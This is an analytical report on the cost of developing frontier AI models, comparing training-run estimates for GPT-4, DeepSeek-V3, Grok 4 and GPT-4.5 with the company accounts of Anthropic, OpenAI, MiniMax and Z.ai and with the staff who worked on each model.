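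### Why GPT-4 can cost $40 million or $800 million

In 2023 the researcher Yafah Edelman estimated that GPT-4 had cost about half a billion dollars, more than twelve times Cottier and colleagues' lowest figure. Edelman was estimating how much capital a developer would need if nobody else helped to pay. The total therefore includes the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, power and other running costs during development, which Edelman assumes lasts a year at most. Hardware makes up about 80 per cent of the total, staff 18 per cent and power 2 per cent.

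A rough calculation supports the figure. At $15,000 each, 25,000 A100s cost $375 million. Edelman thinks the chips account for about 70 per cent of the price of such a machine, which puts the total at about $540 million. Cottier and colleagues reach $800 million for much the same equipment, mainly because they assume that servers and networks cost more relative to the chips. When both estimates count the purchase price, theirs is only about 1.6 times Edelman's.

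Edelman's other evidence is weaker. It includes OpenAI's projected spending of $416 million on computing and data in 2022, which is close to the estimated price of the machine. But that sum was mostly a year's payment for cloud computing rather than the price of one cluster, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

One reader of Edelman's analysis objected that the chips remain useful after training. If a company keeps them for 18 months and spends six months on tests, three on the final run and nine on serving customers, only half of the $375 million, about $188 million, belongs to the model's development. Edelman defended counting the full price, but called it the part of the analysis that inspired the least confidence. The resale value of used chips is uncertain, and it is likely to fall if AI turns out to be unprofitable, which is when the developer would most need to sell them.

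Another reader, who had managed cloud budgets of millions of dollars, pointed out that depreciation formulas assume chips are always busy, but chips sit idle between projects and when customer demand falls. A company's true cost is therefore probably higher than the amortised figure, even if it is well below the purchase price.

| What the figure includes | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
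| Final run, on rented chips | $51 million to $102 million |
| Final run and experiments, amortised hardware | $90 million |
| The same, with staff and energy | About $140 million to $190 million |
| Purchase of hardware and up to a year's running costs (Edelman) | About $500 million |
| Purchase of hardware (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million |

Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million does not show which of these is right. As Meyer reports it, Altman did not say what he was counting. The remark fits the last three rows easily and the second row only barely. It conflicts with the $40 million estimate only if he meant the amortised cost of the final run. Some later reports dropped the "more than" and so presented a minimum as an estimate. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* says Altman confirmed a cost of $100 million.

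Because Microsoft provided the machines, OpenAI didn't have to pay $500 million or $800 million upfront. The estimate of $140 million to $190 million is probably the best guide to the cost of the resources used to build the model.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The same confusion arose over DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report states that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $5.576 million, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, many commentators compared this figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies were spending.

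DeepSeek's figure covers pre-training, further training on longer texts, and post-training of the released model. The company states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster on which the company trained the model.

The formulas suggest that V3's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours is credible. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in that many chip-hours, the chips would have needed to reach about 33 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual standard. That is within Denain and Wu's range, though near the top. DeepSeek also did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster, so that speed was easier to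 reach. These numbers don't imply a hidden stock of chips. Renting the chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

Critics mostly added costs that DeepSeek had not claimed to include. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Even if this is right, that equipment served many projects over several years. The estimate is therefore compatible with a cost of $5.6 million for one training run, just as the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware is compatible with a cost of $40 million to train it.

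It is fairer to compare V3 with GPT-4's final run on rented chips, which would have cost $51 million to $102 million. By that measure, V3 was between 9 and 18 times cheaper. It needed about a sixth of the operations and ran on chips about three times as fast, so it used about an eighteenth of the chip-hours. The gap is smaller still with newer American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

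DeepSeek's claim to have trained a strong model cheaply therefore holds up, but the popular conclusion that anyone could build one for $5.6 million is wrong. Edelman estimates about $24,000 for the closely related H100, and at that price the 2,048 chips alone would have cost nearly $50 million. A newcomer could rent them instead, but would still have to pay for the experiments. Denain and Wu found that final runs took less than a quarter of spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3 and its experiments would have cost at least $25 million before salaries.

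### Models of 2025 and 2026

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive single training run with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, first from chip rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and then from depreciation and electricity. The two results match, but both use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch AI derived it from xAI's public statements about an earlier model, Grok 3, and about how much the company had scaled up training since. It describes those statements as often vague.

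The figure of 246 million chip-hours is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the amount of computation. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which it still listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run. To do that much in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, well above the range Denain and Wu use. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, 29 per cent would have been enough. If it used 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation, the run would have needed 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million.

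Epoch AI estimates the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, from the size of the cluster, because it has better evidence for that than for the amount of computation. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. With a run of 90 to 165 days and rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the lowest values together give $130 million and the highest nearly $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, since every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. The midpoints of the ranges give about $480 million.

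Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives inconsistent cost estimates for GPT-4.5. The main text puts pre-training at about $200 million, but in a footnote Epoch AI expects the model's cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which it rounds to $500 million. The $200 million figure is probably the less careful estimate, because it appears in an illustration of how post-training can replace pre-training.

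GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, has no published cost estimate. Epoch AI thinks its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to need less than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI had found that more reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better results for the money. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training produces a model as good as one that would previously have cost about $200 million. These are round numbers meant to show the size of the saving. OpenAI probably spent more on experiments for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

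GPT-5 also raises the question of what counts as training compute. Developers can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. If it doesn't, the smaller model can look cheap because the estimate omits the cost of training the larger one.

Smaller developers' runs cost far less, though the estimates are no more exact. Denain and Wu estimate that the computing for Hailuo 02, a video generator MiniMax released in 2025, cost $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million.

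Public cost estimates for single training runs have become very rare for models released in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists ten items from May to November 2026, on subjects such as chip sales, revenue and data centres, but none estimates the cost of a single training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds a roughly tenfold increase between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is a doubling each year, slower than either growth rate above. Part of the reason may be that the chart can include only models whose cost someone has managed to estimate.

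Industry leaders had expected costs to grow faster. In August 2023, Amodei said that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025, according to Meyer. In 2024 he told a podcast that current models cost about $100 million and that some in training were "more like a billion", Tom's Hardware reported. No public estimate confirms a $1 billion training run by the end of 2025, though Grok 4's could have come close. Amodei may have been counting more than the final run, or referring to models whose costs outsiders have not been able to estimate.

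If costs grow 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's level, the largest training run of mid-2026 would cost about $1.2 billion. At 3.5 times a year, it would cost about $1.7 billion. Such a projection can be badly wrong for a particular model. Extending the trend from GPT-4.5 would have predicted a higher cost for GPT-5, but the cost did not rise.

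## What company accounts show about total spending

Company accounts cover the spending that estimates of single training runs leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies for years and published no accounts, so outsiders relied on leaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, first published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A week later it filed an amended version with its results for July to September.

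### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's largest expense is computing, listed in its accounts as "compute and infrastructure". According to Daily Sabah, this covers fees to cloud companies, data centre costs, equipment leases and energy. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts it at $7.33 billion for 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the analyst firm Sacra, has the latest quarterly figures.

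| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Total operating expenses | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $2.4 billion | $3.37 billion | $386 million |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $12.65 billion | $4.59 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.98 billion | $16.29 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.86 billion | $17.52 billion | $16.96 billion |

The expense totals for 2024 and 2026 are revenue plus the operating loss, the amount by which expenses exceeded revenue. For 2025, the same sum equals the $12.65 billion that Business Standard reports. Computing made up just over 70 per cent of expenses in 2024 and a little over half in 2026. Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone than in all of 2025.

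The annual figures are more reliable because an outside auditor must check them before a company can list its shares in the United States. The 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Anthropic rents or leases most of its computers, and it records the expense as the capacity becomes available. Its accounts can therefore be compared with estimates that use rental prices or amortised cost, but not with the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware.

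The headline of CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* includes a much larger number, net losses of more than $100 billion. Nearly all of that is an accounting effect, not money spent on chips or staff. Anthropic has issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable to the lenders, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. This and similar changes account for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss for January to September 2026. The operating loss for the same nine months was $1.26 billion.

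Anthropic spent about $50 billion between January 2024 and September 2026 and recovered about $38 billion of that as revenue. By another reasonable measure, it has cost about $9 billion so far, the difference between the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding and the roughly $132 billion it still held in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from almost the same figures that the company "has spent very little money".

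He is right if he means investors' money, of which roughly $9 billion has been spent. But building and running the models cost far more than that, and customers covered most of the difference. A newcomer without customers would have to find that money elsewhere. Anthropic was in that position in 2024, when it spent nearly nine dollars for every dollar it earned.

### Serving customers and building models

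Much of the money in these accounts did not go into building models. Sales, marketing and fees to partners, mostly the cloud companies that resell Claude, came to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The chips used to train new models can also answer customers' questions, so computing costs may cover both.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, is the best available attempt to separate these uses. Anthropic reported a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion for the first half of 2026, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both from the $8.95 billion computing bill leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's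 own use of Claude. In the first half of 2025, the remainder was at least $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion, or about half.

Anthropic does not break down that remainder. It manages its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and gives no figures for pre-training, post-training, experiments, failed runs or internal deployment. Internal deployment may be substantial. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Running Claude for Anthropic's own programmers takes computing power that might otherwise go to training, but it is closer to a staff cost than a research cost. If the estimate for free access is about right, the $5.93 billion is therefore an upper limit on research compute, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

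The split between customers and research also depends on how Anthropic rations its chips. The company says demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available, so giving more chips to research meant turning away sales. The two-thirds share spent on research and internal use reflects Anthropic's choices in one half-year. A company with more chips or fewer customers could build equally good models with a very different split.

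### The share that goes into final runs

Anthropic does not report what its final training runs cost, so the best evidence on how much of research compute such runs take up comes from other companies. Denain and Wu compare OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, using the two Chinese developers' Hong Kong prospectuses.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Estimated share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
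| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu convert each released model's training compute into dollars with the formulas used for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, chip prices and any unknown amounts of compute. Each repetition uses the same chip price and utilisation for every model, because these depend mostly on the market and the period. If these values varied independently between models, the errors would partly cancel out and the result would look more certain than it is.

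OpenAI's total is less reliable than the Chinese ones. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last three months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put 2024 research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would account for about 7 per cent of it.

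The cost of the final runs is the larger source of error, mainly because estimates for GPT-4.5 vary so widely. Epoch AI also assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's o-series models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model. Even at the top of its range, $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would account for only 24 per cent of the $5 billion. It is therefore much more certain that final runs took a minority of OpenAI's research compute than that they took 10 per cent.

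MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video generator. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate falls from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. This lower figure is somewhat too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them.

The published totals for MiniMax's research compute are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the first three months. If it spent a normal amount in those months, the twelve-month total was higher and final training runs made up a smaller share of it.

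Z.ai's total probably also omits some spending, because it covers fees to outside suppliers but not the equipment the company owns or leases for research. However, Z.ai seems to have relied mainly on those suppliers.

Experiments in one year often prepare for models released a year or two later, which are usually larger. If a company's spending is growing severalfold a year, comparing this year's experiments with this year's final runs understates the share of compute used for final runs. Denain and Wu allow for a three-month delay between spending and release. If the true delay is longer, growth explains part of the gap between final runs and total research compute.

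### What a copier could save

If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, a company that already knew exactly what to do might, at best, reproduce a model's performance for a tenth of what the developer spent on research compute. The rest includes work that a copier would still have to do, such as generating training text and testing whether its own software works at full size. It also includes spending on models that OpenAI never released and on research for later ones, which a copier may not need.

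MiniMax and Z.ai show how much of this saving followers make in practice. Both were behind OpenAI and could learn from its products, from published papers and from rumours. MiniMax may also have had more direct help. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent more than three dollars on other research compute, Z.ai about seven and OpenAI about nine. If followers could skip most experiments, final runs should take up most of their research compute, which wasn't the case at MiniMax or Z.ai. MiniMax's lower ratio fits the theory that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

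The totals differ more strikingly, with OpenAI's research compute costing 35 times as much as MiniMax's and 23 times as much as Z.ai's. MiniMax and Z.ai saved money mainly by doing everything on a smaller scale, and only a little, if at all, by devoting a larger share of that spending to final runs. They may have needed less because others had already found what worked, but they were also building less capable models than OpenAI's best. The accounts don't show how much each factor reduced their spending.

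### What an early Claude could have cost

Anthropic's accounts also put a limit on what its earlier models could have cost. Its entire computing bill for 2024 was about $2.4 billion, which covered every training run and experiment that year as well as serving customers. Even if all of it had been research compute, and final runs had taken between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent, the range found at the other companies, all of Anthropic's final runs that year would together have cost between about $230 million and $550 million.

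Given this range, Dario Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars to train is believable. If he meant $30 million to $50 million, the training took between 1 and 2 per cent of the 2024 computing bill. That is a low share for one of the company's main models, but the rest of the bill could have covered other models and larger runs in progress. The comparison assumes that most of the training took place in 2024, though some of it may have happened the year before. A model several times as expensive would also fit the accounts.

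Anthropic developed the Claude models it released in 2023 on earlier and presumably smaller budgets. It earned only $41 million that year, so investors must have paid for nearly all of the models' development.

The same method gives a rough estimate for the first half of 2026. If between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of the $5.93 billion went on final runs, Anthropic spent between $570 million and $1.3 billion on them. A single run could have cost more than $1 billion only if the total was near the top of that range or part of the run's cost fell outside the half-year.

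### OpenAI's leaked accounts and SpaceX's prospectus

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 leaked. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron reported the figures and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of about $20.9 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Because they were audited, these figures deserve more trust than OpenAI's projections for 2022 or the investor documents of 2024, though the public has not seen the notes that would normally explain them.

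| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022 | Under $30 million | $544.5 million | Leaked projection |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | Audited, leaked |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | Audited, filed |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $34.50 billion | Unaudited, filed |
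| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | Filed |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | Filed |

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than sixty times its expected spending for 2022, the year it built ChatGPT and most of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the 2022 figure leaves out employee stock options and the 2025 figure may include them. Part of the increase came from serving ChatGPT's users.

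MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller, but they depended even more on investors. MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai more than eleven times. In Epoch AI's breakdown of their prospectuses, research compute was the largest expense at both companies, making up 45 per cent of spending at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai. Serving customers made up only 12 and 3 per cent, respectively. Total spending is therefore a fairly good guide to the cost of development for companies at this stage.

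SpaceX, which develops the Grok models that xAI began, also published a prospectus in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic, a competitor, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers. At $15 billion a year, the contract would cost Anthropic about twice its total computing bill for 2025. By October the two companies had agreed on more, and Tom's Hardware gives a figure of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. These sums are income for SpaceX and include any profit it makes on the chips, so they can't be used to work out what it spends on Grok. The deal does suggest that at least one developer of frontier models had more computing power than it wanted for its own models.

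### Paying for computers a year or more ahead

Anthropic's prospectus also indicates how early a developer has to commit its money. The company earned $0.40 for each dollar of computing expense in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic attributes the increase partly to having bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It was paying for the chips it had earlier forecast it would need, so when demand grew faster than expected, revenue rose but the computing bill did not rise with it.

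Having to order chips this far ahead adds to the lead time of a model that needs new computers. If a developer waits 12 to 18 months for chips, trains for 90 to 165 days, as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, and then needs six months to finish the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the total is 21 to 29 months. The lower end is close to the 20 months between the start of OpenAI's work on its new training system and the launch of ChatGPT. Research can continue during the wait, but the full-size training run can't begin until the chips arrive.

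Developers can shorten the wait by paying more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, about half of its computing bill. The company says this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in a single quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The quarter's expenses also included $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations, so short-term computing was not the only cause. Anthropic expects to buy more short-term capacity in the near future.

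The wait of 12 to 18 months applies to developers who want more computing capacity than anyone has idle, and smaller models don't require it. Anthropic's computing bill in that quarter averaged $107 million a day, slightly more than the highest estimate of what GPT-4's final training run would have cost on rented chips. A company repeating a run of that size in 2026 would need only a small part of the capacity on the market, and could probably rent it at short notice.

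Anthropic has committed to spend far more in future years than it has spent so far. It has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed sum.

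All of this money has yet to be spent, and much of it will pay for serving customers. But Anthropic cannot easily withdraw from many of the contracts. It has to pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, although it can leave the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if he overestimated its growth by a single year.

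Anthropic therefore had to raise more capital than its past losses explain. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share sale, or $107.3 billion including a private sale to six chip and technology companies. Some of the buyers, including Google's parent company Alphabet, also sell computing power to Anthropic, so part of the money will return to them as payment.

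Outside capital pays for much of Anthropic's hardware before Anthropic spends anything. In one arrangement, which Hindustan Times describes from Bloomberg's reporting, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Anthropic records the expense only gradually, as rent, so its annual spending leaves out most of the capital that had to be in place before training could start.

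### Checking earlier estimates against the accounts

Anthropic's filing offers a rare chance to check outside estimates of its finances. Before the filing appeared, Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue and spending from reports in The Information, a technology news site. Those reports put revenue at $4.5 billion, the loss on one measure at $5.2 billion and spending on training models at $4.1 billion. They also put the gross margin at 40 per cent, meaning that Anthropic kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. Epoch AI inferred from this margin that serving customers had cost $2.7 billion.

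| Anthropic in 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Audited accounts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | 2 per cent too low |
| Computing | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7 per cent too low |
| All other expenses | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | 45 per cent too low |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23 per cent too low |

The estimate was good for revenue and computing but poor for everything else, probably mainly because of staff pay. The reported loss excluded interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often exclude share-based pay from such figures too, but Anthropic's full accounts include it. The reports also described the loss as part of an "optimistic" projection, and Epoch AI called its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

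This result should raise confidence in leaked computing totals, but it provides little evidence about estimates of single training runs. Epoch AI took Anthropic's total from figures leaked from inside the company rather than calculating it from chips and hours, so the comparison mainly tests whether the leak and Anthropic's own forecast were accurate. No one can check how Epoch AI divided the $6.8 billion between research and serving customers, because the accounts don't separate internal use of Claude from research.

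Later leaks were also more accurate about revenue than about figures that depend on costs. Before Anthropic published its third-quarter results, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. The filed figures were $16.96 billion and 15 per cent, so this time the leak understated the company's profitability.

Adding up known contracts gave a less accurate result. Tom's Hardware used the October prospectus to calculate that Anthropic's major computing deals came to between $782 billion and $807 billion. That range includes about $145 billion to $170 billion for agreements without a fixed sum, which the official total of $895.4 billion appears to leave out. The remaining contracts add up to about $637 billion, nearly 30 per cent below the official total. Anthropic had mentioned other deals without describing them, and the official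 total also includes contracts it signed after September.

OpenAI's 2024 research spending, on which the 10 per cent figure is based, has not been checked in a comparable way. The leaked audited statement covers 2025, and the company has postponed its own stock market listing until 2027.

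## How many people it took

The closest evidence of how many people worked on a particular model is the list of names its developer publishes with it. Company accounts show what a developer pays its staff, but not how many of them worked on each model. Some lists put the same person under several headings, so the table counts each person once, whatever their role. Counts for the longer lists are approximate, partly because developers add names in later versions.

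| Model | List published | People named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) | March 2022 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 87 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 280 |
| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | December 2023 | More than 900 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | July 2025 | More than 3,000 |

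The number of people credited on a frontier model rose about a hundredfold in five years, but much of that increase probably comes from a change in who gets credit. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, told Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that the company had about 150 staff when he joined in October 2020. GPT-3's 31 authors were about a fifth of that number. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so the GPT-4 list covers roughly three quarters of the staff. Between the two models, the company grew two and a half times and its list of names grew ninefold.

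GPT-3's authors were mostly researchers and engineers. For GPT-4, OpenAI also credited people who worked on legal questions, communications and pricing. DeepSeek's list of 200 names includes data annotators and business staff, but about 140 to 150 are researchers and engineers. InstructGPT's list is short because its authors started from a model others had trained.

Most contributor lists give little idea of how much time each person spent. Google separates core contributors from people who were only partly involved. Meta is more precise, saying that its core contributors, a little over 200 people, worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project, and everyone else listed for at least a fifth. If they all worked full time while they were on it, those minimums add up to the work of about 200 people over the whole project, well under half the number listed.

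The author lists also leave people out. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, and none is listed as an author. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for designing and managing the computers that trained GPT-4, but did not name the engineers. A company that rents its computers or buys its training data will have a shorter list than one that does the same work itself.

### Trainers, product builders and the whole company

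"The team behind ChatGPT" can mean the people who trained the model, the people who built the chat product, or everyone at OpenAI. These groups differ greatly in size.

OpenAI names fewer than 20 core contributors to GPT-4's pre-training. Most of them led a particular part of the work, such as the supercomputer, the data or the design of the model. Many others worked under them, so the training run took more people than the core list includes.

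The group that built the chat product was also small at first. Morikawa worked in Applied, the part of OpenAI that turns models into products. In the summer of 2022, Applied had about 30 engineers and a handful of designers and product managers, who also ran Codex, DALL-E 2 and the GPT-3 API. A few of these engineers joined some designers, some researchers and Greg Brockman in one room to try out product ideas. Morikawa doesn't say how many people were in the group, but his description suggests about 10 to 20.

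Morikawa dates the start of ChatGPT's development to that summer, several months later than John Schulman does. They were probably describing different work, since Schulman's team was training the conversational model and Morikawa's group was building the product around it. The 87 people OpenAI credited in ChatGPT's launch post include both groups, along with people who had trained the underlying GPT-3.5 model.

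OpenAI had somewhat fewer than 375 employees when ChatGPT came out. A year later Morikawa put the total at roughly 700, and The Information reported 770. By then Applied, the company's product group, had 130 engineers and about 20 designers and product managers. A figure of 150 people could therefore refer to all of OpenAI in 2020 or to Applied in late 2023, but neither is a count of the people who built ChatGPT.

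Other developers were no larger when they released their first competitive models. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 300 late in the year, according to The Information. It released Claude in March, when its staff was probably closer to the lower number. DeepSeek had about 200 employees when it released V3, by most accounts, so its list of contributors includes nearly everyone at the company and is a poor measure of how many people the project required.

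xAI announced itself in July 2023 with a team of twelve, including Elon Musk, and released its first Grok model that November. Grok-2, the first version to come close to the leading models, followed in August 2024. The company had grown by then, but good figures for its staff at that date are lacking, and the founding twelve are a poor guide to how many people Grok-2 needed.

### GPT-4 in person-years

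A person-year is one person working full time for a year. It allows a fairer comparison than a count of names, because ten people who each gave a tenth of their time count as one. The calculation has two steps:

person-years = contributors × share of time × duration in years

staff cost = person-years × yearly cost per person

For GPT-4, only the number of contributors is well known, so the other inputs need a low and a high value.

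| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 280 | 280 |
| Average share of time | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Duration | 1 year | 2 years |
| Person-years | 70 | 280 |
| Yearly cost per person | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Staff cost | $21 million | $168 million |

The shares of time are guesses. The two-year period starts when OpenAI began work on its new training system, and the one-year period starts with the GPT-3.5 test run. For pay, the low case uses the $89 million OpenAI expected to spend on staff in 2022, or roughly $300,000 per person if it employed about 300 people on average that year. That figure leaves out stock options, so the high case doubles it.

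The high case would have kept 140 people busy full time for two years, about half of OpenAI's average staff over the period. That is possible, but a higher figure would be hard to reach because the company was also developing other models and selling access to them. The low case seems too low, because the list credits not only lawyers and press officers but also people who did little else for a year. A figure between 100 and 200 person-years seems most likely. That would cost tens of millions of dollars, in line with what Cottier and colleagues found for staff.

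Neither case includes the contractors, Microsoft's engineers, or the people who developed GPT-3 and the methods GPT-4 inherited from it.

Using 2026 pay levels would make GPT-4 look far more expensive. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of that year, or about $322,000 per employee. At almost $1.3 million per employee per year, the high case for GPT-4 would rise to about $360 million. But nearly two thirds of Anthropic's personnel cost was stock, which had become very valuable, so the fourfold difference from OpenAI's cost per employee in 2022 does not reflect four times as much work.

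### How staff numbers have grown

Anthropic's growth is the best documented. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) takes its later figures from the company's prospectus.

| Date | Anthropic's employees |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | About 300 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 |

Anthropic has roughly tripled in size each year since the start of 2023. Much of that growth has little to do with training models, since a company with billions of dollars in sales also needs salespeople, accountants and recruiters. Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to keep standards high, but it still roughly tripled in size that year.

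OpenAI's growth after 2023 is harder to measure. Press reports suggest that its staff grew around 1.7 times a year, much more slowly than Anthropic's. Market-research firms, which do not publish their methods, have put its staff at about twice the number in press reports. Because these figures differ so much, an outsider can say little more than that OpenAI has several times as many employees as when it launched ChatGPT.

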